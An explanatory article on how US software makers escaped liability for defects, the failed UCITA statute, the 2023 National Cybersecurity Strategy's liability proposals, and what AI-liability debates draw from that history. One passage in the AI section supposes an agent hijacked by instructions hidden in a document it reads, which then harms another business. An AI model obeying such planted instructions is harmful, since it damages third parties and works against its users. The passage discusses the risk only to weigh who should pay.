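# Software makers' freedom from liability and the 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy as precedents for AI liability

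## How did US software makers avoid liability for defects, and why did a law on software contracts fail?

Software liability is the legal responsibility of those who make or sell software for harm caused by its defects. In the United States, people and businesses harmed by faulty software have for decades rarely recovered money from its makers. In March 2023, the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy criticised the contract terms that software companies use to disclaim liability, and proposed legislation to make them liable for insecure products. People arguing over who should pay for harm from artificial intelligence (AI) now cite both the software makers' protection from liability and the attempt to end it.

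Software makers' broad freedom from liability comes from the contracts under which they supply programs, combined with several doctrines that judges developed mostly with other goods in mind. No general statute exempts software, though Congress has passed narrow measures such as the Y2K Act of 1999, which limited lawsuits over programs that mishandled the change of date to the year 2000.

A claim for compensation usually rests on contract or tort. In contract, the claimant argues that the defendant broke a promise, such as a warranty, which is a promise about quality. A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, while strict liability applies even if the defendant took reasonable care. Product liability, the set of rules that holds makers and sellers liable for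 harm caused by defective products, draws on negligence, strict liability and warranty.

### Licences, disclaimers and caps

Software companies usually license a program rather than sell it, which means they give customers permission to use it on stated terms. In the 1990s, boxed programs often came with those terms inside the plastic wrapping, and customers accepted them by opening the package or running the program. Lawyers call this a shrinkwrap licence. Online, customers now accept the terms by clicking "I agree", and AI companies' terms of service work in much the same way.

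Courts accepted the shrinkwrap licence only gradually. In *Step-Saver v. Wyse* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a disclaimer printed on the package came too late, because the buyer and seller had already made their contract by telephone and purchase order. Five years later, in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, another appeals court enforced a licence packed inside a retail program, because the buyer could read the terms and return the program for a refund. The same court applied that reasoning to mail-order computers in 1997. In 2000, the Supreme Court of Washington described the ProCD approach as the overwhelming majority view in *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation*.

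Once a licence binds the customer, its terms decide most disputes. The default rules are in Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law on sales of goods that almost every state has enacted and that courts have commonly applied to software. Under Article 2, a merchant's sale carries an implied warranty of merchantability, a promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. It can also carry a warranty of fitness for the buyer's particular purpose if the seller knows that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment. A seller can disclaim both warranties. Under the version in Minnesota Statutes, *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties*, a disclaimer of merchantability must use the word "merchantability" and, in a written contract, must be conspicuous. The phrase "as is" usually works as a disclaimer too.

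A seller can also limit what the buyer recovers if a promise still applies. The New York Uniform Commercial Code's *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy* allows a contract to limit the buyer to a refund or repair. The contract may also exclude consequential damages, meaning knock-on losses such as lost profits, unless the exclusion is unconscionable, or too one-sided to enforce. The code presumes that limiting these damages is unconscionable for personal injury from consumer goods, but not for commercial loss.

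*Warranties and Disclaimers in the Electronic Age* (Hillman and Barakat, 2009) measured how widely companies used these powers. The study began with Amazon's hundred best-selling software titles on 5 November 2007 and excluded 34 that had no licence on the maker's website and 12 that were upgrades or multi-user versions. That left 54 titles from 15 companies. For 53 of them, the licence disclaimed express warranties (explicit promises of quality) that the company had made on its own website. Apple's site, for example, advertised that the Leopard operating system could run Windows on a Mac, but the licence warranted only the disc or other medium carrying the software.

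The survey covers warranty disclaimers for best-selling consumer software, so it gives no figure for caps on damages or for the contracts that large businesses negotiate. Fourteen of the 53 disclaimers were ambiguous, though Hillman and Barakat thought courts would probably enforce them. They also accept that many companies that reserve the right to refuse a complaint still fix the problem to protect their reputation. Customers are unlikely to notice the terms beforehand. When Hillman surveyed 92 of his own first-year contract-law students, few generally read online terms beyond the price and the product description.

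### Mortenson v. Timberline

The Washington case shows how such terms affect a customer with a large loss and good evidence of a bug. M.A. Mortenson, a nationwide construction contractor, had used Timberline's bidding software since at least 1990. The program compared subcontractors' bids and found the cheapest combination. In July 1993 Mortenson sent a purchase order for eight copies of a newer version to Timberline's local dealer, who signed it. That December, while Mortenson was preparing a bid for work at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, the program displayed "Abort: Cannot find alternate" 19 times in one day. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the job, then learned its price was about $1.95 million too low. The whole bid was $70 million, according to *Liability Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In* in the trade magazine ENR.

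Mortenson sued for breach of express and implied warranties. A Timberline memorandum dated two months before the purchase order then came to light. It described a bug that appeared when four conditions occurred together, and Timberline had concluded in it that the bug did not seem to be a major problem. Other customers had apparently encountered the same bug, and some had received a newer version. Timberline's lead programmer acknowledged that the four conditions could reproduce Mortenson's error message.

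Timberline relied on its licence, which appeared on every diskette pouch and inside the manuals. The licence excluded consequential damages on any legal theory, including negligence and strict liability, and capped Timberline's liability at the licence fee. Mortenson answered that the purchase order was the whole contract and that its staff had never seen the licence. It said the dealer's representative had opened the packages and installed the program himself.

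The Supreme Court of Washington ruled for Timberline by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that the purchase order could not be the complete contract, because it left open details such as how many hours of technical support Timberline would provide. The licence was therefore part of a "layered" contract, one whose terms arrive over time, and Mortenson agreed to it by using the software, whether or not anyone had read it. The majority also found that the cap was not unconscionable, because Mortenson was an experienced commercial buyer, the terms were in capital letters, and such licences were standard in the industry. It reasoned that a hidden defect discovered later could not make the clause unfair when the contract was made.

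Justice Sanders, joined by Justice Alexander, accused the majority of "blind deference to software manufacturers' preferred method of conducting business". He thought the parties had a binding contract as soon as the dealer signed the purchase order, so the licence was only a proposal to change that contract. He would have sent the case back to determine whether Mortenson had agreed to the change.

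Because Timberline won on summary judgment, without a trial, no court decided whether the bug caused the loss or whether Timberline had been careless. The trial judge said he might have ruled differently if the case had arisen in 1985. Mortenson did not try to add tort claims until four months after it filed its appeal, and the courts refused to allow them. Those claims would have faced other obstacles too.

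### The obstacles in tort

The largest obstacle is the economic loss rule, which usually bars tort claims for purely financial loss, without injury or damage to other property. The rule is justified on the grounds that businesses can divide financial risks by contract, and that a single error could otherwise expose a company to claims from an unlimited number of people. *Washington Supreme Court Announces the Death of Contracts*, by the law firm Miller Nash, says that in Washington's construction industry only the contract used to count "if nothing broke and no one bled". The rule varies by state and has exceptions. In the 2013 case the article discusses, *Donatelli v. D.R. Strong Consulting Engineers*, Washington's highest court loosened the rule and let property developers pursue negligence claims against an engineering firm they had hired.

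Strict product liability applies only to products, and it is unclear whether software is one. The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers, defined a product in its 1998 restatement of product liability law as tangible personal property, with some room for close analogies. A program on a disc looks tangible, but a download or an online service does not, and the fault usually lies in the information, not the disc. Courts have been reluctant to apply strict liability to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had fallen gravely ill after relying on a mushroom guide. But the court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might resemble the charts. This uncertainty gives a claimant's lawyer a reason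 to hesitate before financing a long case.

A claimant suing for negligence must show that the software maker fell below a standard of care, the level of precaution that a court or statute requires. Programmers mostly lack the licensing boards and settled professional practice that doctors and engineers have, and courts have declined to hold them to a professional's standard. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal judge refused to recognise a new tort of "computer malpractice". Claimants could still sue for ordinary negligence, but almost every complex program contains errors, so a bug alone is weak evidence of carelessness. The claimant needs evidence that a reasonable company would have found and fixed it.

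When a security flaw leads to harm, it is usually because a criminal exploited it. The software maker can then argue that the intruder's deliberate act was an intervening cause that relieves the maker of responsibility. Courts commonly reject this defence when the crime was foreseeable, especially when the risk of crime was the reason to take care. A company that sells a faulty lock, for example, could hardly claim that a burglary was unforeseeable. But the claimant must still establish which flaw the intruder used and whether the customer had failed to install an available fix.

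### Who can still recover

These barriers do not fall equally on everyone.

| Barrier | Customer who loses money | Stranger who loses money | Person physically injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | Usually decisive | No agreement, so no cap, but also no promise to enforce | Do not ordinarily bind a stranger; courts are wary of caps on a consumer's injury claim |
| Economic loss rule | Blocks most negligence claims | Usually decisive | Does not apply |
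| Doubt over "product" | Seldom reached | Seldom reached | Serious for standalone software; slight for a car or device with software inside |
| No settled standard of care | Matters if a negligence claim survives | Matters if a negligence claim survives | Makes negligence harder to prove |
| Criminal as intervening cause | Arises in security cases | Arises in security cases | Arises in security cases |

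Mortenson was a customer who lost money, but software defects can also harm outsiders, such as a bank that must replace its customers' payment cards after thieves exploit a flaw in a shop's software. Because the bank never accepted the software maker's licence and its loss is purely financial, it may have no claim in either contract or tort. People who are injured have the best prospects, especially when the program is part of a machine. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million against Toyota over a fatal crash, after hearing expert evidence of defects in the car's throttle-control software. Nobody had to decide whether software is a product, because a car plainly is one.

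Some paying customers have won too. FindLaw's *Protecting Consequential Damages Waivers In Software License Agreements* discusses decisions such as *RRX Industries v. Lab-Con* (1985), in which a federal appeals court upheld consequential damages for a buyer despite a clause that excluded them. The contract limited the buyer's remedy to repairs, but the supplier never got the program to work properly, so the court set aside both the limit and the exclusion. Other courts treat the two clauses separately and enforce the exclusion even when the repair remedy fails. Customers could also recover if a negotiated contract contained a firm promise or if they could prove fraud. Liability for software therefore existed throughout, mostly for bodily harm or where a supplier's contract failed to exclude it.

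### A statute for software contracts

By the 1990s the software industry was winning many of its contract cases, but the law was unsettled. Courts had disagreed over shrinkwrap licences, and they were applying a law about goods to software, which companies licensed. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, whose members the states appoint to draft model statutes, spent most of the decade on a remedy, a proposed Article 2B of the UCC. The ALI, its partner on the UCC, withdrew its support. In a memorandum of 7 May 1999, quoted by the Association of Corporate Counsel, three ALI members of the drafting committee declined to advise on a successor. They wrote that the draft was too inflexible to keep up with changing technology and that the Conference's guiding aim seemed to be speed. The Conference then adopted the text as a freestanding model law, the Uniform Computer Information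 Transactions Act (UCITA), and proposed it to all 50 states in 1999 (Flores 2003, *UCITA Revealed*).

UCITA confirmed that a customer could accept a standard licence by conduct, even after paying and without knowing its individual terms. It added some protection for buyers of mass-market software who first saw the terms after paying. They could reject the terms and return the program for a refund plus the reasonable cost of sending it back.

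The act's rules on quality closely followed Article 2. The text survives in the Code of Virginia's *Warranty and obligations concerning noninterference and noninfringement* and the sections after it. A merchant warrants that a program is fit for its ordinary purposes unless the licence disclaims the warranty, and the words "as is" are normally enough to disclaim it. Any wording that would disclaim merchantability under Article 2 also works under UCITA. The Code of Virginia's *Contractual modification of remedy* (2000) lets a licence limit the customer to a refund and exclude commercial losses. It presumes an exclusion unconscionable only where it covers personal injury under a consumer contract for a program contained in consumer goods. It also addresses the problem in *RRX* by providing that if the agreed remedy fails, the exclusion of consequential damages fails too, unless the licence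 expressly makes the two independent, which a lawyer could do by adding one sentence to every licence.

Software publishers and other information industries backed the act. Its critics included consumer groups, libraries, insurers and large business users of software, who objected to more than the warranty rules. According to Nextgov's *Gilmore signs UCITA* (2000), the act let vendors disable software remotely to repossess it, and let them block the transfer of a licence. The safeguards against remote disabling included 45 days' notice and the customer's separate consent. But the retailer Circuit City told a Virginia advisory committee that a vendor could avoid them by terminating the contract and triggering an "automatic restraint" built into the program. Virginia's reviewers accepted a revised version of Circuit City's amendment to close the gap, according to the Joint Commission on Technology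 and Science's report *Uniform Computer Information Transaction Act* (2001).

Virginia was the first state to enact UCITA, in March 2000, but delayed its effect until July 2001. Maryland's governor signed a version in April 2000 that took effect that October, making Maryland the first state where the law applied, according to FindLaw's *Maryland Adopts Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*. No other state enacted it.

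Two states' adoption of UCITA could still affect customers anywhere, because a publisher could specify in its licence that Virginia law applied. Iowa responded in 2000 with what became known as a "bomb-shelter" law, North Carolina and West Virginia did the same in 2001, and Vermont followed in 2003. Vermont Statutes' *Choice of law in computer information agreement* (2003) is typical. It lets a resident or locally based business void a clause that selects the law of a UCITA state, and Vermont law then governs the contract. WilmerHale's *Proposed Uniform State Licensing Law Is Losing Ground* pointed out a weakness in these laws: a customer sued in Virginia or Maryland would have to persuade a court there to decline the case or disregard the contract's choice of law.

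The Conference had sought an endorsement of UCITA from the American Bar Association, the main national body of lawyers, which traditionally reviews the Conference's uniform laws. In February 2003 the association declined to take a position, and a UCITA bill died in an Oklahoma senate committee, as Insurance Journal reported in *UCITA Legislation Dies in Okla; NCCUSL Withdraws Resolution Before ABA* (2003). That August the Conference disbanded its UCITA committee and stopped paying to promote the act. Its president, K. King Burnett, blamed "intense and incessant politics" and opposition from consumer groups, insurers and libraries. Miriam Nisbet, who led a coalition of more than sixty organisations against the act, replied that it was "the wrong act as well as the wrong time", according to a newsletter from the American Library Association, which also opposed it, *ALA News Re. NCCUSL ANNOUNCES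 DECISION ON UCITA AND PRESS RELEASE* (2003).

UCITA's opponents kept a statute that favoured licensors out of 48 states, but they did not make software makers liable. Washington never enacted UCITA, yet its highest court reached the result that UCITA prescribed under Article 2, and observed that the act's drafters had meant to adopt the same line of cases. UCITA would have settled the law against customers who relied on *Step-Saver*, and it would have let licensors avoid *RRX* by changing the wording of their contracts. Because the act failed, customers could still make arguments based on both cases, but no one gained a new right to sue. The act dealt with contracts, so the obstacles to tort claims would have remained even if it had passed.

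The ALI later tried a different approach, approving its Principles of the Law of Software Contracts in May 2009. In *Contract Law in Context*, Hillman (2010) describes serving as the project's Reporter, or lead drafter. The Principles include a warranty that software supplied for payment has no material hidden defects that the supplier knew of at the time, and the supplier cannot disclaim it. Such a warranty might have helped Mortenson, given the memorandum Timberline wrote before the sale. However, the Principles are nonbinding recommendations to judges and legislators.

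## What did the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy propose, and what came of it?

The ALI's Principles dealt with contracts and with defects of every kind. The next push for liability came from people worried about national security, and it concerned software that lets attackers in. Congress had set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan group of lawmakers and outside experts, to plan the country's response to cyber threats. In March 2020 the commission recommended a law making companies that assemble finished software products liable for damage from attacks on known, unpatched flaws. The Record's news report *The struggle for software liability* said in late 2024 that the government had adopted roughly 80% of the commission's 82 recommendations, but not the one on liability.

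The Biden administration revived the idea in its *National Cybersecurity Strategy*, released on 2 March 2023. In Pillar Three, the administration argued that markets penalize companies too little for selling vulnerable software, and often reward them. It wrote that many vendors ship products with insecure default settings or known flaws, and build in other companies' code without checking it. Citizens bear the losses when attackers get in. A company that can disclaim all liability by contract has even less reason to test a program before releasing it.

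Customers cannot easily correct this by buying safer software, because few can tell a secure program from an insecure one. That argument recurs in the 123 articles surveyed in *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate*, a January 2024 report from DFRLab, part of the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council.

### The liability objective, clause by clause

The proposal, Strategic Objective 3.3, is about a page long. In it, the administration promised to work with Congress and the private sector on legislation. It needed Congress because a White House strategy cannot create a right to sue or override state contract and tort law.

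The White House wrote that any new law should stop software makers "with market power from fully disclaiming liability by contract". The words "market power" and "fully" both narrow the proposal. A small company without market power could still disclaim all liability, and a large one could perhaps still cap what it pays, since a cap is not a full disclaimer. The White House gave no test for market power and no minimum for a cap. It also didn't mention the economic loss rule, which would remain an obstacle to liability even without disclaimers. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser 2025) notes that reformers typically want legislators to curtail or abolish that rule too.

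The strategy also called for the law to set "higher standards of care for software in specific high-risk scenarios". Other software makers would have an ordinary duty to take reasonable precautions, and the White House accepted that even the best security programme cannot prevent every vulnerability. Officials did not list the high-risk scenarios. Medical devices and aircraft are obvious candidates, but DFRLab notes that organisations in high-risk and low-risk sectors buy many of the same general-purpose programs. The maker of an email program may not know whether a hospital or a bakery is running it.

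The strategy proposed a safe harbour that would protect companies from liability if they could show they had followed specified practices for developing and maintaining software securely. The White House wanted to draw these practices from existing guidance such as the Secure Software Development Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework's practices include evaluating components from outside suppliers, choosing secure default settings and investigating reports of flaws.

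Much about the design of a safe harbour remained undecided. In *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*, Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024) ask whether compliance should bring complete immunity or only a presumption in the company's favour, and whether companies could certify their own compliance or would need outside certification. They also concede that nobody has good data on which practices improve code, or by how much. A safe harbour could therefore reward effort that does little for security.

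The last clause concerned open-source software, which developers publish for anyone to use and modify, usually free of charge. The White House wanted responsibility to fall on companies that build open-source components into commercial products, not on the components' developers. Few reformers dispute this. Only nine of the articles in DFRLab's survey raised the question, and none favoured making open-source developers liable. The legal scholar Choi has since argued the opposite in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. He compares donated code to donated food, for which the common law gave charities no exemption from liability, and calls it impractical to expect commercial vendors to inspect every open-source package they use.

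### Insecure software and faulty software

The objective covered only insecure software, not all defective software. It would not have helped Mortenson, the contractor that underbid after a bug in Timberline's program, because no attacker was involved in the loss.

Musser thinks reformers are wrong to attach liability only to flaws that an attacker exploits, as nearly all current proposals do. In 2017, hackers sponsored by Russia inserted malicious code, known as NotPetya, into accounting software from the Ukrainian company Linkos Group. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update that shut down computers around the world. Each incident caused losses of about $10 billion. Commentators largely agree that CrowdStrike cut corners and that Linkos could hardly have kept out such skilled intruders. Yet these proposals would expose a company like Linkos to lawsuits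 and spare CrowdStrike.

Linkos would not necessarily lose such a lawsuit, because under a rule like the one in the 2023 strategy it could argue that it had taken reasonable precautions. It is harder to defend a rule that would not hold CrowdStrike liable. Reformers reply that liability for every bug would be excessive, and that security flaws matter more to national defence. Musser answers that engineers often disagree about whether an attacker could exploit a particular bug, and that a harmless bug can become a vulnerability if somebody discovers a new attack technique. He also expects companies to rush out poorly tested fixes for minor vulnerabilities, since they would be liable for the vulnerability but not for a fix that crashed their customers' machines.

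### Judging the product and the process

Jim Dempsey, who teaches at Berkeley's law school, welcomed the strategy in *Cybersecurity's Third Rail* (2023) on the day it came out. He compared software makers to early carmakers, who argued that they owed drivers nothing because they sold only to dealers and bought their parts from other firms. In 1916 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected those arguments in a case about a faulty wheel and held Buick responsible for the finished car. If the same principle applied to software, a court or legislature would still have to decide which flaws a responsible company would have caught.

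In January 2024, Dempsey's *Standards for Software Liability* proposed looking at a company's product to decide whether it is liable, and at its process to decide whether to shield it. In *On Software Liabilities* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier describes the result as three categories of flaws: easy ones that the vendor should have found and fixed, ones so obscure that nobody could reasonably expect the vendor to find them, and those in between. Courts would sort out the in-between cases, as they already do with defective cars.

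Dempsey calls the easy flaws a floor. If an attacker exploited one and caused damage, the maker would be liable however carefully it had worked. For hard-to-detect flaws, a company could claim a safe harbour by showing that it had followed an approved development process.

Path traversal, a flaw that Dempsey cites as a possible entry on the list, shows the difference. Suppose a program lets users open documents from one folder but fails to check the file names they type. An attacker can type "../" in a name to get out of that folder and read files that users should never see, such as stored passwords. Suppose too that the company behind the program trained its staff, reviewed its code and followed NIST's framework throughout. Customers who suffered a break-in would have no claim if the safe harbour depended on process alone, but they would have one under Dempsey's scheme because the product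 contained a well-known flaw. According to Resilient Cyber's *Software*, a newsletter article about the paper, Dempsey objects that a supplier can follow current standards and still ship something unsafe.

Jeff Williams, who helped create a widely used list of the top ten web-security risks, called the scheme unworkable. In a comment quoted by Resilient Cyber, he wrote that every type of flaw includes examples that range "from completely obvious to insanely complex", and that he would find it hard to blame a developer for the complex ones. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses had more than 900 entries in January 2024, so writing the list would not be easy. Regulators could meet much of his objection by including only flaws that they can define narrowly, such as a password written into the code. But a shorter list would send more disputes to slow and expensive litigation over whether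 a design was defective.

### Better security or compensation

Whether Dempsey's floor is too harsh depends partly on the purpose of liability. Giving vendors a reason to improve security and compensating victims are compatible aims, but they call for different rules. Of the 123 articles in DFRLab's survey, 41 pursued the first aim and 56 endorsed the second; both counts include the 25 articles that did both. DFRLab warns that its sample may not represent the whole literature, but its main argument does not depend on the counts.

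A legislator who mainly wants better security needs clear standards that companies can follow, and a safe harbour gives companies a reason to follow them. An agency could enforce the standards before anyone suffers harm. A legislator who mainly wants to compensate victims might prefer strict liability and have little use for a safe harbour, because a customer's loss is just as large when the company was careful. The articles that favoured compensation did endorse strict product liability more often than negligence.

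Software updates create a similar conflict. If a vendor stays liable after issuing a fix, it has more reason to write secure code in the first place and victims are compensated, but customers have less reason to install the fix. DFRLab found few articles that had worked through this problem.

The White House complained in 2023 that citizens bore the ultimate cost of insecure software, but its proposal was designed mostly to encourage companies to make safer software rather than to compensate victims. If an attacker broke into a product whose maker qualified for the safe harbour, the customer would still bear the loss.

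### When one flaw harms millions of users

A standard of care and a safe harbour help a court decide whether a company is liable, but they do not determine how much it must pay. *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* (Musser, September 2025) addresses that question. Every customer of a software company receives the same code, so a bad update or a large attack can harm all of them within hours. The losses then spread to people who never dealt with the company, such as those who lose money when an airline's computers fail. A handful of companies also dominate many software markets. Four firms hold more than half the market for endpoint protection, the software that guards individual computers, and CrowdStrike alone has 20%. If a court judgment bankrupted CrowdStrike, its customers would have fewer companies to buy protection from.

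An obvious solution is to cap damages. The Solarium Commission's 2020 draft would have allowed claims for economic losses above $75,000 and limited liability to 15% of the developer's annual revenue. Musser noticed that the draft did not make clear whether the cap applied to each claimant or to all claimants together. If 425 large companies could each recover up to 15%, the developer could owe almost 64 times its annual revenue. If the cap covered all claims together, the first few victims to win judgments could take all the money, so every victim would have a reason to sue immediately.

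Musser suggests letting the developer convert the lawsuits against it into a single mandatory class action, because companies with the largest losses could opt out of an ordinary one and sue separately. The court would divide a limited fund, set as a percentage of the developer's annual profits, among everyone with a claim. The developer would choose this only if the claims against it exceeded the fund.

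This would protect the company from bankruptcy, but the worse the disaster, the smaller the share of their losses that victims would recover. Musser also switches from a cap based on revenue to a fund based on profits, and a fast-growing company that loses money would have no profits to share.

In *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, Musser also proposes restricting who can sue. He would treat software development as a profession, like law or medicine, and let clients and others in a close contractual relationship with the developer sue for malpractice, even over bugs that no attacker exploited. CrowdStrike's business customers could then sue, but parties outside the contract, such as the bank that has to replace payment cards, still could not.

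### Objections to liability

Software companies object that liability would slow innovation and raise costs. Henry Young of BSA, a software trade group, told The Record that companies preoccupied with liability might spend less time on "higher-value activities". Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, replied that carmakers had survived regulation and lawsuits. But DFRLab's researchers warn that analogies with cars hide how much software varies, from a calculator app to the systems that run a cloud data centre.

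Schneier argues that insecure software is already expensive, but that the owner of the attacked network bears the whole cost. Liability would move part of that cost to the vendor, which could then raise its prices. Bambauer and Teplinsky warn that large companies may lobby for costly but not very effective safe-harbour rules because smaller competitors could not afford to comply with them. They suggest that legislators could set different requirements for companies with market power.

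The industry also argues that the market already punishes careless vendors and that customers can negotiate better terms. Security experts interviewed by The Record answered that few customers have the bargaining power or knowledge to do so. Another complaint is that liability would punish companies for crimes committed by others. Schneier replies that courts routinely divide responsibility among several parties, for example after a car crash, so a vendor could be held liable for only its own part.

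The free-speech objection is that programmers express ideas in code, so a government standard for writing programs might restrict speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Liability for a break-in would likewise depend on what a program did on a customer's computer. *Corley* was a copyright case, though, and does not settle how judges would treat a security standard. The objection is strongest for people who publish code for others to read and adapt, and the White House had proposed not to hold most of them liable.

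### From the implementation plan to the 2026 strategy

In July 2023 the White House published its *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2023), which divided the work into initiatives for federal agencies. Senior officials continued to support liability in public. Jen Easterly, who led the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, told a House committee in January 2024 that she wanted a liability regime with a measurable standard of care and a safe harbour, as Assured (2024) reported.

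The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, held a symposium with legal experts in April 2024. A few weeks later, BSA hosted a discussion between officials and software companies. By late 2024, according to The Record, officials were still undecided on the basic design. The legal experts had urged them to rely on tort lawsuits, but the officials were considering a more regulatory approach, at least for setting the standard of care. Nick Leiserson, an official in the office, said that "all options are on the table". He expected the consultation to finish by the end of March 2025, more than two months after the next presidential inauguration.

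Experts gave The Record several reasons for the slow progress. They disagreed about what counts as reasonably secure software, and technology might outrun any standard that Congress wrote into law. Congress would probably have to classify software as a product before anyone could bring product-liability claims. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council blamed a lack of political will and said the White House too often deferred to industry. Some thought strict rules in the European Union might eventually lead American companies to accept a milder US law.

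The Biden administration left office in January 2025, apparently without sending Congress a bill, although the Solarium Commission had drafted a statute in 2020. In November 2025, Musser observed that courts and legislators had so far paid the issue relatively little attention and that the Trump administration had shown no particular interest in it.

By then the new administration had started to loosen security rules for companies that sell software to the government. These rules did not let injured customers sue, but they were the closest thing to a binding federal standard for secure development, and some reformers had hoped to base a safe harbour on them. In June 2025 President Trump signed an order that rescinded prescriptive requirements for federal information technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), reports that the administration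 also removed parts of Executive Order 14144, which Biden had signed in his last week in office, and reversed an effort to set stricter security requirements for government software suppliers. The June order kept NIST's work on the Secure Software Development Framework.

On 6 March 2026 the administration replaced the 2023 strategy with a seven-page document, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026). It contains no plan to make software makers liable and no safe harbour. It mentions liability only in a promise to streamline regulation to "reduce compliance burdens, address liability, and better align regulators and industry globally". The White House did not specify whose liability it meant, or whether it wanted more or less. Because the phrase appears in a list of ways to reduce burdens on business, it more likely means protection for companies than new claims against them.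 Mayer Brown likewise treats the document as a departure from the Biden administration's attempt to shift liability toward software developers.

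## What do people arguing about AI liability take from this history?

Even before the Trump administration dropped the plan to make software makers liable, people arguing about AI had begun to draw very different lessons from it and from the longer history behind it. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who advised the White House in 2025, credits software's freedom from liability with much of America's growth. Under Biden, the Commerce Department raised the 2023 strategy's safe harbour as an idea to examine for AI. Others argue not from software liability itself but from related histories where the rules were different, such as the legal immunity of websites or the market for cyber insurance.

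### A warning drawn from internet platforms

The simplest lesson is that governments should not let AI companies leave their users to pay for defects, as software companies did. The 2023 strategy made that criticism of software companies. Recent critics of AI companies, however, tend to start from the example of internet platforms rather than software licences.

The law professor Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that past immunity has led technology investors and executives to expect every new technology to get its own rules. Her main example is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which for thirty years has protected websites from liability for what their users post. She thinks the threat of lawsuits keeps dangerous products off the market, partly because investors will not fund a product that carries high liability.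 She writes that lawsuits made cars safer and forced drugmakers to disclose risks that regulators had missed. Josh Marshall makes a similar argument in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, where he describes the rise of Big Tech as a story of externalities, costs that a business imposes on other people without paying for them.

The platforms are an imperfect parallel. Congress gave websites immunity by statute, so it could prevent a repeat by refusing AI companies a similar law. Software makers instead used disclaimers, which require no act of Congress, and AI companies can do the same.

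Defenders of the software industry can also reply that users got something in return, because companies with little fear of lawsuits could release cheap products quickly and improve them later.

### Ball's "liability wall"

Ball makes that case in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He uses "liability wall" to mean the contract disclaimers and obstacles in tort law that have long protected software makers. He says software has been the main driver of American innovation and growth for at least two decades, and fears that tort liability could end that.

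Ball would keep the protection from liability for traditional software, but he doubts that it can last for AI and is not sure that it should. No statute grants the protection, so judges could remove it one case at a time, much as they created strict product liability in the twentieth century without legislation. He thinks it is already weakening, and his examples include a lawsuit against Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed and featured in terrible car crashes. He overstates that example, because a federal appeals court let the claim go ahead but did not find Snap liable.

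He also finds it hard to defend a rule under which users always pay. Suppose a company uses an AI agent for its accounts, and an attacker hides instructions in a document the agent reads (prompt injection). The agent then causes another business a loss. The user could not have foreseen the error, and the other business had no part in the arrangement.

Ball outlines two compromises. In the first, AI developers would accept a central regulator in exchange for complete protection from liability or a firm limit on it. The regulator could be a government agency like the Food and Drug Administration or a private body like the one that oversees securities brokers. In the second, developers would accept liability for negligence, but a company that followed industry best practice would have a safe harbour. A start-up with a different approach to safety could ignore the best practices and rely on its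 liability insurance. The second compromise is close to what the White House proposed for software in 2023. Ball worries that political interests would distort a central regulator's work, and that courts would gradually erode the limits on negligence claims.

Ball's more adventurous idea is to return to contracts. AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate terms for each commercial use, with prices based on estimated risk. A developer might cover millions of dollars of losses for a florist but offer a hospital much less. Legislators could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish basic information about how their models were trained and how they perform. Companies that took part would get protection from tort claims. Ball accepts that this would not work for catastrophes such as an accidental pandemic, for which he suggests collective insurance like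 the nuclear industry's or a version of one of his compromises.

A reader commenting on the essay raises the most serious objection, which is that the hard cases involve a careless developer and an injured person who has no contract with it. Ball says the contracts could include compensation for bystanders. But the developer and its customer would then decide how much a bystander receives, subject to any legal minimum, and the shield would take away the bystander's right to sue. The bystander could then be worse off than one hurt by ordinary software, who usually isn't bound by the software's licence.

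### Did missing liability cause insecurity or growth?

The warning and the success story both depend on causal claims that nobody has tested well. To show that missing liability made software insecure, a researcher would need to compare similar programs whose makers did and did not face lawsuits. Car software is an imperfect comparison because carmakers, who are liable for injuries, also answer to safety regulators and pay for recalls, and any of these could explain better code. Trends over time are also hard to interpret, because while licences were shifting losses to customers, businesses connected their computers to the internet, programs grew far larger, and criminals found new ways to profit from break-ins.

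Lawsuits over stolen data come closer to testing whether liability makes computers safer. In 2002 California became the first state to require companies to tell people about breaches of their personal information, and class actions followed. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) cite a 2015 Ponemon Institute study that put a breached company's average legal costs at $1.07 million, more than it spent on investigating the breach or notifying victims. They argue that the insurance these companies bought did little to strengthen their security. That counts against the idea that liability reliably improves security. It is weaker evidence about software makers, because the companies sued were mostly retailers and others that had lost the data, and they could not fix a vendor's code.

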